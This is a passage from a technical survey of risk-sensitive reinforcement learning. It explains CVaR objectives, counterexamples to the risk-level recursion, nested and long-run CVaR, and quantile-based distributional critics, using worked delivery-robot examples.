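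$$W_T(s,b) = -\,b^+, \qquad W_t(s,b) = \max_a E\big[W_{t+1}\big(s',\, b - r(s,a)\big)\big]$$

The best action depends only on *s* and *b*, so the robot does not need to store the rest of its history. The planner then picks the *y* that maximises *y* + *W*₀(*s*₀, *y*)/α, where *s*₀ is the starting state.

In the example, the best *y* is 3. At the junction, a robot with intact cargo needs a further return of 3 to reach *y*. It takes route B, which provides 3, because route A falls short by 103 in 5% of runs. A robot that has dropped its cargo needs 203, which neither route can provide. It takes route A, where the average shortfall is 198.5, compared with 200 on route B. The expected shortfall over all runs is therefore 0.1 × 198.5 = 19.85, and the CVaR is 3 − 19.85/0.2 = −96.25.

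The search over *y* has to cover the whole range. For a single policy the formula is concave in *y*, but the best policy changes with *y*, which can create extra peaks. The example has a second peak at *y* = 10, where the robot always takes route A and the value is −117.5. A search that started near 10 and only moved uphill would stop there.

The method is exact, but it has two practical drawbacks. Because *b* is continuous, even a task with a handful of states becomes one with infinitely many states. The range of *b* also depends on the units and size of the rewards, so a grid of *b* values that works for one task may not work for another.

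The other cost is a sparse reward. Because the only reward arrives at the end of the run, a learning algorithm gets no early information about which actions helped. In a discounted task with no final step, the difficulty is worse. The recursion becomes

$$W(s,b) = \max_a\, \gamma\,E\Big[W\Big(s',\, \frac{b - r(s,a)}{\gamma}\Big)\Big]$$

This equation contains no separate reward term, so *W* = 0 everywhere satisfies it. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* proves that zero is the only bounded solution. The correct *W* is unbounded because the shortfall grows with *b*. The recursion is guaranteed to converge to it only if the starting guess belongs to a narrow class of unbounded functions, and it is unclear how to keep a neural network within that class.

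The paper's remedy is to add *b*⁺ to *W*, which gives a bounded function and creates a reward at every step:

$$\tilde r = b^+ - (b - r)^+$$

This is the amount by which the step reduces the remaining shortfall. Without discounting, return capping uses the same per-step reward. In general, the discounted total is *y*⁺ − (*y* − *X*)⁺, which ranks policies the same way as the original terminal reward.

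Unlike return capping, the new form works for discount factors below 1, where repeated updates converge to the correct solution from any bounded starting guess. If no reward exceeds *r*<sub>max</sub> in size, the planner can cut off values of *b* beyond ±*r*<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ) without changing the answer. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.95, for instance, *b* only needs to range from −20 to 20. The planner divides this interval into a grid. Rounding *b* in one direction gives a lower bound on the true value, and rounding in the other gives an upper bound. The error shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing.

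### Tracking the risk level

Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, added a different number to the state, the current risk level. They used a result by Pflug and Pichler that applies the dual form of CVaR one step at a time. For a fixed policy that takes action *a* in state *s*,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X \mid s) = \min_{\xi}\, \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\;\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\,\xi(s')}(X \mid s')$$

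The adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor ξ(*s*′) of at most 1/α, and the altered probabilities must add up to 1. The risk level in the next state is α times that factor. In the cargo example, the adversary raises the chance of dropping the cargo from 10% to 50%, a factor of 5, so the risk level after a drop is 0.2 × 5 = 1. After an intact first leg, the factor is 0.5/0.9 and the risk level is about 0.11. These levels correspond to the whole distribution after a drop and the worst ninth otherwise, as used above. Bad luck raises the risk level, which makes the robot less cautious afterwards.

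To optimise the policy, they let the robot choose the best action for each combination of state and risk level:

$$V(s,\alpha) = \max_a\, \min_{\xi}\, \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,V\big(s',\, \alpha\,\xi(s')\big)\big]$$

The risk level lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid works whatever the units of the reward. A single calculation also seemed to give the best policy for every initial risk level. Many later methods built on this recursion, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles among human drivers.

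Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone also interpreted the risk level as a budget for errors in the model. Suppose the true transition probabilities at each step equal the model's multiplied by unknown factors, and the product of these factors along any run is at most 1/α. A policy's CVaR at level α is then its lowest expected return under such errors. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call 1/α a perturbation budget for this reason.

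At α = 0.1 the budget is 10. Over ten steps, this allows one transition to be ten times as likely as the model predicts, or all ten to be about 1.26 times as likely. Over 100 steps, it allows a factor of only 1.023 at every step. If a simulator underestimated the probability of a harmful transition by a factor of 1.05 at each of 100 steps, the combined factor would be about 130, and α would have to be below 0.008 to cover it. In long tasks, the budget therefore covers a few large errors more easily than small errors at every step.

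### A counterexample to the risk-level recursion

The 2015 paper claimed that its recursion finds the optimal policy if the grid of risk levels is fine enough. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample that has two starting states and a single decision.

The robot starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α = 0.5. In state 2 it always receives 10. In state 1 it chooses between a safe action, which returns 0, and a gamble, which returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

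A robot that takes the gamble receives −50 in 20% of runs, 10 in 50% and 100 in 30%. The worst half consists of all the runs at −50 and three fifths of the runs at 10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. A robot that takes the safe action receives 0 in the worst half of its runs, so its CVaR is 0. Choosing at random between the two actions cannot give a higher CVaR than the safe action alone, so the best possible CVaR is 0.

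In the recursion, the adversary gives state 1 some probability *w* in place of 0.5. The multiplier is *w*/0.5, and the risk level in state 1 becomes 0.5 × *w*/0.5 = *w*. The adversary can choose any *w* from 0 to 1. At level *w*, the gamble has a CVaR of −50 if *w* is at most 0.4 and 100 − 60/*w* if it is larger. Weighting this by *w* and adding (1 − *w*) × 10 for state 2 gives the total value of each action:

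$$\text{gamble: } \max\{10 - 60w,\; 90w - 50\}, \qquad \text{safe action: } 10 - 10w$$

| *w* | Gamble | Safe action | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | **−14** | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| 1 | 40 | **0** | 40 |

The lowest value in each column is in bold. For the two actions, these are the true CVaRs, −14 and 0. The recursion instead takes the higher of the two actions' values at each *w*, and then takes the lowest of these. This gives 4, which no policy can achieve.

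The error comes from swapping a maximum and a minimum. To find the best CVaR, one first fixes a policy and then finds the *w* that is worst for that policy. The recursion fixes *w* first and then picks the best action for it, so the robot in effect takes the safe action when *w* is below 0.6 and the gamble when it is above. A real robot cannot do this, because *w* is part of the CVaR calculation and not something that happens in the world. Answering the adversary's move is always at least as good as moving first:

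$$\max_\pi \min_w\, \theta_\pi(w) \;\le\; \min_w \max_\pi\, \theta_\pi(w)$$

where θ<sub>π</sub>(*w*) is the value of policy π at *w*. The 2015 proof assumed that the two sides are equal. Here they are 0 and 4, and a finer grid does not close the gap.

At *w* = 0.6 the two actions tie, so the recursion may still choose the safe action and get only the value wrong. Hau and colleagues give a second example in their appendix, which shows that the recursion can also choose the wrong action. Both starting states are again equally likely and α = 0.5. State 2 returns 200, and state 1 offers three actions. The payoffs of *a*₁ below reproduce all the values that Hau and colleagues report.

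| Action in state 1 | Return | Value at level 0.5 in state 1 | True CVaR of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | 600 with probability 0.75, otherwise −600 | 0 | 0 |
| *a*₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a*₃ | −100 or 400, equally likely | −100 | 50 |

The recursion assigns state 1 a risk level of 0.5. At that level *a*₃ looks worst, so the recursion selects *a*₁ or *a*₂ and predicts a CVaR of 100. The true CVaR of either choice is 0, while *a*₃ would have given 50. The recursion never selects *a*₃ at any initial risk level, although *a*₃ is the best action for every α between 0.375 and 0.6875. Making the payoffs of *a*₁ more extreme can make the loss arbitrarily large, and with other starting probabilities and payoffs the error can occur at any α between 0 and 1.

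### Why fixed policies and VaR escape the problem

Pflug and Pichler's original result is correct because it concerns a fixed policy. The outcomes can be grouped by next state. The adversary first chooses the total probability *w*<sub>s</sub> of each group, which is *p*<sub>s</sub> under the model. Within a group, the adversary can then raise the conditional probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *p*<sub>s</sub>/(α*w*<sub>s</sub>), which is the cap for CVaR at level α*w*<sub>s</sub>/*p*<sub>s</sub>. Once the totals are fixed, the groups do not affect one another, so the adversary can minimise each one separately. With a fixed policy, there is no maximum over actions to swap with the minimum. Hau and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the error because the recursion evaluates fixed policies correctly. The interpretation of α as a budget for model errors also remains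 valid, because it holds for each policy separately.

VaR has a recursion that also works for optimisation. If the next state is *s* with probability *p*<sub>s</sub>, then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_{u}\Big\{ \min_s\, \mathrm{VaR}_{u_s}(X \mid s) \;:\; \sum_s p_s\,u_s \le \alpha \Big\}$$

Here the planner may let a fraction α of all runs fall below the target, and it chooses what fraction *u*<sub>s</sub> may do so in each next state. In Hau and colleagues' first example, α = 0.25 and the two next states are equally likely, so the planner can allow 45% of runs to fail in state 1 and 5% in state 2. The gamble in state 1 fails in 40% of its runs, so its VaR at level 0.45 is 100. The return from state 2 is 10. The VaR of the whole policy is the smaller of these two values, 10, compared with 0 for the safe action.

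Choosing the policy and choosing the allowance are both maximisations, so their order does not matter. The policy also picks an action separately in each state, so that choice can be moved inside the minimum over states. This is why the quantile gradient in Luo and Delage's method can learn one step at a time. An earlier version of the VaR recursion, by Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2022), needed a smaller correction. When a range of values all qualify as the α-quantile, their equations give the upper end of the range instead of the intended lower end.

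These errors can occur even when a risk measure is coherent. Entropic VaR, which limits the adversary by relative entropy instead of a cap on each outcome, is also coherent. Hau and colleagues show that a published recursion for it is wrong even for a fixed policy. They give one that is correct for a fixed policy, but it fails when used to find the best policy.

### Contradictory risk levels

The swapped maximum and minimum explain how the recursion reaches a wrong value, but the result is still a policy, which takes some action at each risk level. Godbout and Durand ask when the recursion's value for such a policy equals its true CVaR. They prove that the two are equal exactly when one can assign a risk level to every point of every possible run so that three conditions hold:

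1. The level at the end of a run is α times the factor by which the true CVaR calculation multiplies that run's probability.
2. In every state, the levels of the possible next states average to the current level, weighted by the model's probabilities.
3. The policy's action at the assigned level is the action the robot takes in that run.

In the appendix example, the recursion produces a policy that takes *a*₂ in state 1 at levels up to 0.5 and *a*₁ above that. When the policy starts at level 0.5, the adversary's best factors are all 1, so the level in state 1 is still 0.5 and the robot takes *a*₂. The worst half of the runs are then exactly those that pass through state 1. The true CVaR calculation doubles their probability, which raises the level in state 1 to 1. But at level 1 the policy would take *a*₁, which would produce different runs. No assignment can therefore meet all three conditions.

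When the conditions conflict, the recursion's value is always too high. This makes the policy look safer than it is, which is the worse kind of error for a safety method. A Markovian policy takes the same action at every level, so the third condition has no effect and the policy's value is always correct. The value is also correct for some policies that depend on the level. For example, the policy that takes *a*₃ at levels of 0.5 and above and *a*₂ below has a correct value of 50, which is the best possible CVaR at α = 0.5. However, the recursion selects a different policy, whose value is inflated to 100.

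Even a corrected search would not recover one policy for all risk levels. In the same example, the best action in state 1 is *a*₂ if the robot starts at α = 0.25, *a*₃ if it starts at 0.5 and *a*₁ if it starts at 0.75. Godbout and Durand show that the robot arrives in state 1 with a level of 0.5 in all three cases, so a policy that depends only on the state and the level would have to take three different actions in the same situation. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters, but leave open whether, for a single initial level, there is always an optimal policy whose value the recursion computes correctly.

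They describe Bäuerle and Ott's approach as limited to one initial risk level as well, but this seems too pessimistic. The inner problem does not contain α, which appears only in the search over *y*. One table of *W* therefore serves every risk level, and only the search has to be repeated. In the example, the best values of *y* at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 0, 200 and 600. These are also the amounts the robot still needs when it arrives in state 1, so the three cases stay distinct. The expected shortfalls are as follows:

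| Amount still needed in state 1 | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *a*₃ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (α = 0.25) | 150 | 0 | 50 | *a*₂ |
| 200 (α = 0.5) | 200 | 200 | 150 | *a*₃ |
| 600 (α = 0.75) | 300 | 600 | 450 | *a*₁ |

*Reward Redistribution* likewise obtains the policies for all risk levels in one run, up to the accuracy of its grid. The risk-level method's main remaining advantage is its convenient range from 0 to 1, and the bounded form of *b* reduces that advantage.

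### Nested CVaR

Another way to avoid time inconsistency is to change the objective. Nested CVaR applies CVaR at every step to the value of what follows:

$$V(s) = \max_a\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\,r + \gamma\,V(s')\,\big]$$

This is the ordinary Bellman recursion with CVaR in place of the expectation. The best policy is Markovian in the ordinary state, and a plan that is best at the start is still best later. In the cargo example at α = 0.2, the robot takes route B whether or not it has dropped its cargo.

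However, the value of nested CVaR is not the average of any fixed fraction of the worst runs. Suppose that a task has two steps, each with an independent 10% chance of a collision that costs 100, and that α = 0.1. The chance of two collisions is 1%, and the chance of exactly one is 18%. The worst tenth of runs therefore contains all the runs with two collisions, and the rest of it has one. The static CVaR is

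$$\frac{0.01 \times (-200) + 0.09 \times (-100)}{0.1} = -110$$

Nested CVaR is calculated backwards from the second step. The worst tenth of outcomes at that step are collisions, so its value is −100. Adding this to the first step's score gives −200 with probability 0.1 and −100 otherwise, so the worst tenth averages −200. The robot would score −200 only if it collided at both steps, which happens in one run in a hundred.

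The difference comes from the adversary's budget for model errors. Static CVaR gives the adversary one budget of 1/α for the whole run, while nested CVaR renews it at every step. Under nested CVaR with α = 0.1, the adversary can make a two-step run up to 100 times as likely, enough to make two collisions certain. The gap widens in longer tasks. With 20 such steps, the static CVaR is about −457, or between four and five collisions. The nested CVaR is −2,000, which corresponds to a collision at every step, an event with a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

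A designer could raise α at each step to compensate, but there is no general conversion from the static level to the per-step level. In the two-step task, a level of √0.1 ≈ 0.316 at each step keeps the total budget at 10, but the nested CVaR is then about −63, well above the static CVaR of −110, because the static version lets the adversary use the whole budget on one step and the nested version splits it evenly. Matching −110 would take a level of about 0.18 in this task and a different level in another. *Reward Redistribution* cites similar objections, that policies for nested risk are harder to interpret and often overly conservative. The nested objective still makes sense when each step's outcome matters in itself and earlier losses should not justify later risks, as with injuries to other people. The designer then has to choose α by examining the policies it produces, because α is no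 longer the share of runs that the score covers.

### Long-run CVaR of the cost per step

Some machines run for years with no natural endpoint. For such systems, *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies the CVaR of a single step's cost once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. In terms of rewards, this is the average reward over the worst α fraction of steps, rather than over the worst α fraction of runs.

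The order of the steps does not affect this score. A machine that has a costly step at random one time in ten has the same long-run CVaR as one that has 100 costly steps in a row after every 900 good ones. But the second machine's worst 100-step shifts consist entirely of costly steps, while the first would almost never have such a shift. The objective therefore suits problems where each step's cost matters on its own. It would be a poor choice for a motor that can survive brief overheating but not an hour of it.

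This objective needs no extra number in the state. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula again uses a threshold *y*, but it now applies to each step separately, so the rewards collected earlier are irrelevant. For a fixed *y*, the planner maximises the long-run average of the adjusted reward

$$y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,(y - r)^+$$

which is an ordinary risk-neutral problem. The remaining difficulty is that the right *y* is the VaR of the rewards under the current policy, and it moves as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues update three estimates from one continuous run, without needing the transition probabilities. The first is the VaR, which they adjust with the simple quantile rule from the previous sections. The second is a value for each action in each state, based on the adjusted reward. The third is the policy, which moves gradually towards the actions with the highest values. It changes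 more slowly than the VaR estimate, so that the estimate can keep up.

They prove that the policy converges to a local optimum, provided that the best action in each state is strictly better than the others and that the policy comes close enough to the optimum late enough in training. The local optimum may not be the best policy. Suppose a robot chooses between routes A and B at every step, with a little noise in the rewards because the theory requires continuous costs. It can again get stuck on route A, because at α = 0.1 and *y* = 10 the average adjusted reward is about −45 for A and −60 for B, although always taking B would give a long-run CVaR of about 3.

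In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, Wang and colleagues' method ended closer on average to the best CVaR than an earlier learning method by Rojas and Lee (2025), and its preferred actions changed less often during training. When the transition probabilities and costs are known, an algorithm by Xia and colleagues (2023) finds the global optimum rather than only a local one.

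## Learning the whole distribution of returns and acting on its tail

Most of the planning methods in the previous section need a model of the task, whereas distributional reinforcement learning works from recorded transitions. In ordinary value-based learning, a neural network called the critic estimates the expected return of each action in each state. A distributional critic estimates the whole distribution of that return, so one can compute the CVaR of every action from its output. Many methods have the robot take the action with the highest CVaR in each state, but this rule does not in general maximise the CVaR of the return over the whole run.

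### Training a critic to predict quantiles

Write *Z*(*s*, *a*) for the random return that follows action *a* in state *s*. It satisfies a Bellman recursion in which both sides are distributions:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma\,Z(s',a')$$

The *D* means that the two sides have the same distribution, and *a*′ is the action the policy takes in the next state. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Bellemare and colleagues showed in 2017 that each application of this recursion brings any two estimates of the distribution closer in Wasserstein distance (in its simplest form, the average gap between matching quantiles). For a fixed policy, repeated updates therefore converge to the true distribution.

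A network can only output finitely many numbers. The 2017 method, C51, fixes 51 possible returns in advance and learns a probability for each, so the designer has to know the range of returns beforehand. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) does the reverse. Its algorithm, QR-DQN, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. It takes DQN, the standard deep version of Q-learning, and replaces the single output per action with *N* outputs θ₁, …, θ<sub>N</sub>, which estimate the quantiles at levels

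$$\tau_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{N}$$

With *N* = 5, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that they lie at midpoints because each output represents a fifth of the distribution, and the median of the returns in that fifth is the single number closest to all of them.

The training loss compares every output with every target:

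$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \rho_{\tau_i}\big(r + \gamma\,\theta_j(s',a') - \theta_i(s,a)\big), \qquad \rho_\tau(u) = u\,\big(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\big)$$

With the targets held constant, a gradient step of size χ changes θ<sub>i</sub> by χ times the quantity τ<sub>i</sub> minus the share of targets below θ<sub>i</sub>. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and the critic's quantiles for the next state and action are −30, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The targets are then −31, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

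| Level | Current estimate | Share of targets below it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 | 0.2 | −0.1χ |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.1χ |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 | +0.1χ |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.8 | −0.1χ |
| 0.9 | 12 | 1 | −0.1χ |

The target of −31 is far below the lowest estimate, but it moves that estimate no further than a target of −11 would, because the update depends only on whether the target is above or below the estimate. Most implementations smooth the loss near zero. In the version in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019), errors smaller than a constant κ are squared, as in the Huber loss from robust statistics. Smoothing makes training more stable, but the fitted values are then only approximately quantiles.

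Unlike Luo and Delage's quantile method, QR-DQN uses one next action for all levels, the one with the highest mean.

### Reading off the CVaR

CVaR at level α is the average of the quantiles below α, so we compute it by averaging the lowest α*N* outputs. In the example, the CVaR at α = 0.4 before the update is (−10 + 0)/2 = −5.

The number of outputs limits which risks the critic can represent. On route A, which returns −100 in 5% of runs and 10 otherwise, the quantiles at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are all 10, so even a perfectly trained critic with five outputs would not represent the collisions. With twenty outputs, the quantiles at the lowest two levels, 0.025 and 0.075, are −100 and 10, and their average is the correct CVaR of −45.

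*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) removes the fixed grid. Its network, IQN, takes a level τ as an extra input and returns the quantile at that level. Training draws the levels at random between 0 and 1. To estimate CVaR, one draws levels only between 0 and α and averages the outputs. Other ways of drawing τ give other distortion risk metrics, the weighted averages of CVaR from the first section. For instance, drawing half the levels from the full range and half from below 0.1 gives half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1. The paper uses this method to train cautious and risk-seeking Atari players.

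### Worst Cases Policy Gradients and soft actor-critic

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2020), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, brought a distributional critic and CVaR to simulated driving. Their method is an actor-critic: a second network, the actor, chooses the action, and training moves it towards actions that the critic scores highly. The critic predicts only a mean *Q* and a variance *V*, and treats the return as normally distributed. The CVaR then has a closed form:

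$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q - \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{V}$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (Yang and colleagues use the same formula, adapted to costs, in a later paper discussed below.)

Two numbers per action are easy to learn, but the normal curve is a poor fit for rare collisions. Route A has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 24, which gives the following estimates:

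| Risk level α | True CVaR of A | 5 quantiles | 20 quantiles | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 10 | −1 | −15 |
| 0.1 | −45 | 10 | −45 | −38 |
| 0.05 | −100 | 10 | −100 | −45 |

A critic of this kind is too pessimistic at mild risk levels and far too optimistic at strict ones. It also has the same fault as spread penalties, because its score is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The route that returns 3 in 80% of runs and 1,000 in the rest would score about −498 at α = 0.1, although it never returns less than 3.

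Tang and colleagues also made α an input, so that one trained controller can drive boldly or cautiously in the same situation. They tested it on two driving manoeuvres and report that cautious policies performed much better than those from other methods when the simulation's parameters changed.

Most later work for continuous actions builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and rewards the actor for keeping its actions somewhat random. *OVD-Explorer* (2023) describes the distributional version, DSAC, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2020. With η as the weight on randomness, its target is

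$$r + \gamma\,\big[\,Z(s',a') - \eta \log \pi(a' \mid s')\,\big]$$

DSAC trains two quantile critics and uses the lower of their two predictions at each level, since a single critic tends to overestimate.

DSAC learns a policy for one risk level at a time. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) extends it to a range of levels, so an operator can change the level without retraining. Like the actor, the critic needs the risk level as an input, because the return after an action depends on how cautiously the robot behaves from then on. Researchers have since used quantile critics on legged robots, which the next section covers.

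Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, constrain the CVaR of cost using a critic that models the cost distribution as a normal curve. A multiplier increases the penalty on cost whenever the CVaR exceeds the limit. They motivate this with a two-step task in which each move gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, with a limit of 1.95 on total cost. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8, yet it exceeds the limit in 81% of runs. However, their constraint applies only to the future cost from each visited state, not to the cost already incurred. With a limit of 10, a robot that has already incurred a cost of 9 still satisfies the constraint if the CVaR of its remaining cost is 8.

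### The best CVaR in every state optimises neither objective

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that a similar omission undermines the usual way of choosing actions, which is to take the action with the highest CVaR in each state, as IQN's risk-averse agents do. This method does not in general optimise either static or nested CVaR, even in tasks where the best policy is Markovian.

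The following example restates their counterexamples with numbers. The risk level is 0.4, and a robot tries a door that is open half the time. If the door is open, the robot earns 100 and the run ends. If not, the robot can either wait for help, which always earns 10, or try a second door, which is also open half the time and earns 100 if open.

A robot that always tries the second door earns 0 in 25% of runs and 100 in the rest, so its static CVaR at level 0.4 is (0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 100)/0.4 = 37.5. A robot that waits has a CVaR of 10. But at the second door, the critic predicts a return of 0 or 100 with equal probability. That gamble has a CVaR of 0 at the same level, so the robot waits.

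The mistake is to apply the 0.4 level again at the second door. Half of all runs have already ended well before reaching it, so the worst 40% of all runs make up 80% of those that do reach it. The correct level there is therefore 0.8, at which the gamble has a CVaR of 37.5.

Waiting is optimal under nested CVaR here, but a small change to the task makes the rule agree with static CVaR instead. Suppose that before the first door, the robot must choose between a guaranteed 10 and trying both doors. The critic correctly predicts a 25% chance of failure, so the robot tries the doors, which is right for static CVaR. Under nested CVaR, the second door is worth 0, so the whole attempt is worth 0 and the robot should take the guaranteed 10.

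Actor-critic methods have the same problem when they train the actor to raise the CVaR of the future return from every stored state. The problem does not affect a single decision made at the start of a run.

### A threshold that follows the rewards

Lim and Malik's correction keeps the quantile critic and changes how the robot uses it:

1. In the starting state, take the action with the highest CVaR and set a threshold *y* to the VaR of its return.
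2. After each reward *r*, replace *y* with (*y* − *r*)/γ.
3. In every later state, take the action with the smallest expected shortfall, which the critic estimates as the average of (*y* − θ<sub>i</sub>)⁺.

In the first version of the door task, suppose the critic has learned the distribution of returns for trying both doors. The VaR of this distribution at 0.4 is 100. The robot earns nothing at the closed door, so *y* stays at 100. Waiting falls short of *y* by 90, and trying the second door falls short by 50 on average, so the robot tries the second door.

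Training is the same as in QR-DQN, except that it stores the threshold with every transition and uses the third rule to choose *a*′ in the target. Bäuerle and Ott add this same threshold to the state, but here the critic does not take it as an input. The robot therefore needs less data, because it does not have to experience each transition under many thresholds. However, the critic has to use the same distribution for each action at every threshold.

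Lim and Malik prove that the procedure executes the optimal policy if that policy is unique and Markovian and the critic has already learned its returns. In some small tasks, they also saw it find optimal policies that depend on the past. The delivery robot that may drop its cargo is such a case. The choice between routes A and B is the robot's last decision, so the return of each route does not depend on the threshold, and the rule picks A after a drop and B otherwise. The procedure can fail when further decisions follow, because the distribution of returns after an action then varies with the threshold.

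It is an open question whether training converges to the right distribution, and the door task shows how training can fail. If the critic starts with the distribution for waiting, the VaR at 0.4 is 10. Waiting then has no shortfall and the second door has a shortfall of 5, so the robot keeps waiting and the threshold stays at 10. Return capping can get stuck in the same way when it estimates its cap from a poor policy.

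*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) makes the related criticism that the threshold comes from the learned distribution, so errors in one affect the other. It also objects that the correction works only for CVaR, and proposes TQL, a method that covers other risk measures, has a convergence result and did better in the paper's own experiments. Lim and Malik themselves note that stored thresholds go out of date when the policy changes.

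Their experiments support the correction. In one task, the robot chooses three times between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The best policy without memory always chooses the riskier reward when α is above about 0.63. The usual rule switches to the safer reward at the last decision when α is below about 0.83, because it ignores the rewards already collected. The corrected method had a higher CVaR at every level tested.

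They also trained policies to decide when to exercise stock options, using a price simulator fitted to ten large American stocks from 2005 to 2015. On prices from 2016 to 2019, the corrected method again did better, most clearly at small α. This is weak evidence about tails, because each policy was tested on only ten real price sequences. In the Atari game Asterix, at α = 0.25, the usual rule produced a worse CVaR than risk-neutral training after 30 million steps, while the corrected method did best overall, though this comparison rests on three training runs.

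### Putting the collected reward back into the state

Recent theoretical work mostly uses a larger state, letting the critic depend on the reward collected so far. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* lists two examples. Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) use this state to plan with whole return distributions for a broad class of objectives, including static risk measures. Bäuerle and colleagues (2026) propose a new distributional recursion for static risk, but it still has the sparse reward of Bäuerle and Ott's original method.

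The same list of static methods includes work by Moghimi and Ku (2025), whose *Beyond CVaR* concerns static spectral risk measures. These are the distortion risk metrics from above, written as weighted averages of the quantiles:

$$\rho(X) = \int_0^1 w(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(X)\,du$$

The weight *w*(*u*) is never negative, never increases with *u* and integrates to 1. CVaR has weight 1/α for *u* up to α and zero beyond it. Half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1 has weight 5.5 up to 0.1 and 0.5 beyond it, so good runs still affect the score. With this mixture, the route that returns 3 or 1,000 scores 102.7 and route B scores 3, whereas the two routes score the same with CVaR alone.

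The collected reward is enough for these measures too. With the mixture above, one fixes *y* and maximises the expectation of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,X + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(y - \frac{(y-X)^+}{0.1}\Big)$$

For a fixed *y*, the CVaR objective is the expected value of a function of the total return, so a robot that tracks the reward it has collected can treat the problem as risk-neutral. The algorithm must still search over *y*, and a mixture of several CVaR levels needs a separate *y* for each.

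### Optimistic exploration

A critic's estimate of the lower tail reflects only the outcomes in its data, so route A looks perfectly safe until the robot has its first collision there. Overestimates of risk last longer, because if one of the first few runs on a good route ends badly, a cautious robot avoids that route and never collects the data that would correct its estimate.

Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, address the second error. They apply a familiar principle from risk-neutral learning, which is to treat an option as good until the data rule that out. If *F* is the critic's cumulative distribution for an action that the robot has tried *n* times in a state, they replace it with

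$$\tilde F(x) = \Big(F(x) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}\Big)^+$$

for every *x* below the highest possible return. This takes a probability of *c*/√*n* away from the worst outcomes and gives it to the best one. The form comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far a sampled distribution can lie from the true one. The robot then picks actions by the CVaR of the shifted distribution.

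Suppose the highest possible return is 10, *c* = 0.5, and collisions on route A occur at exactly their true rate of 5%. After 100 tries the shift is 0.05, which removes all the collisions from the estimate and gives a CVaR of 10 at α = 0.1. After 400 tries the shift is 0.025 and the CVaR is −17.5. The estimate falls below route B's value of 3 after about 130 tries, by which time the robot has had six or seven collisions. Keramati and colleagues say their method is for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. A physical robot would have to do this learning in a simulator.

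They prove that the critic still converges with the shift when it evaluates a fixed policy in a task small enough for a table. With a large enough *c*, its CVaR estimates are also optimistic at all risk levels simultaneously, with high probability. There is no such proof for finding the best policy. Their robot also uses the rule that Lim and Malik later criticised, and they acknowledge that a policy without memory can be suboptimal.

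All three of their tests used α = 0.25:

- In a machine-replacement task, the best policy runs the machine through 25 states and replaces it only in the last. The optimistic method quickly reached the optimal CVaR. Keramati and colleagues could not get Chow and Ghavamzadeh's 2014 actor-critic to work even here, and they mention its many settings as one difficulty.
- In a simulation of HIV treatment, the policy chooses among four drug combinations every 20 days, and the drugs' effectiveness varies at random. Optimism learned a better CVaR faster than IQN and than the same algorithm with occasional random actions in place of the shift.
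- In a diabetes simulator, they tuned each method on one simulated adult and tested it on three others. The share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar fell from 11.2% to 4.2%, from 2.3% to 1.4% and from 3.3% to 1.7%, compared with random exploration.

The diabetes result suggests that optimism can reduce harm during training if it shortens training enough. But α = 0.25 is a mild level, and these tests don't show how the method performs when a collision happens only once in a thousand runs.

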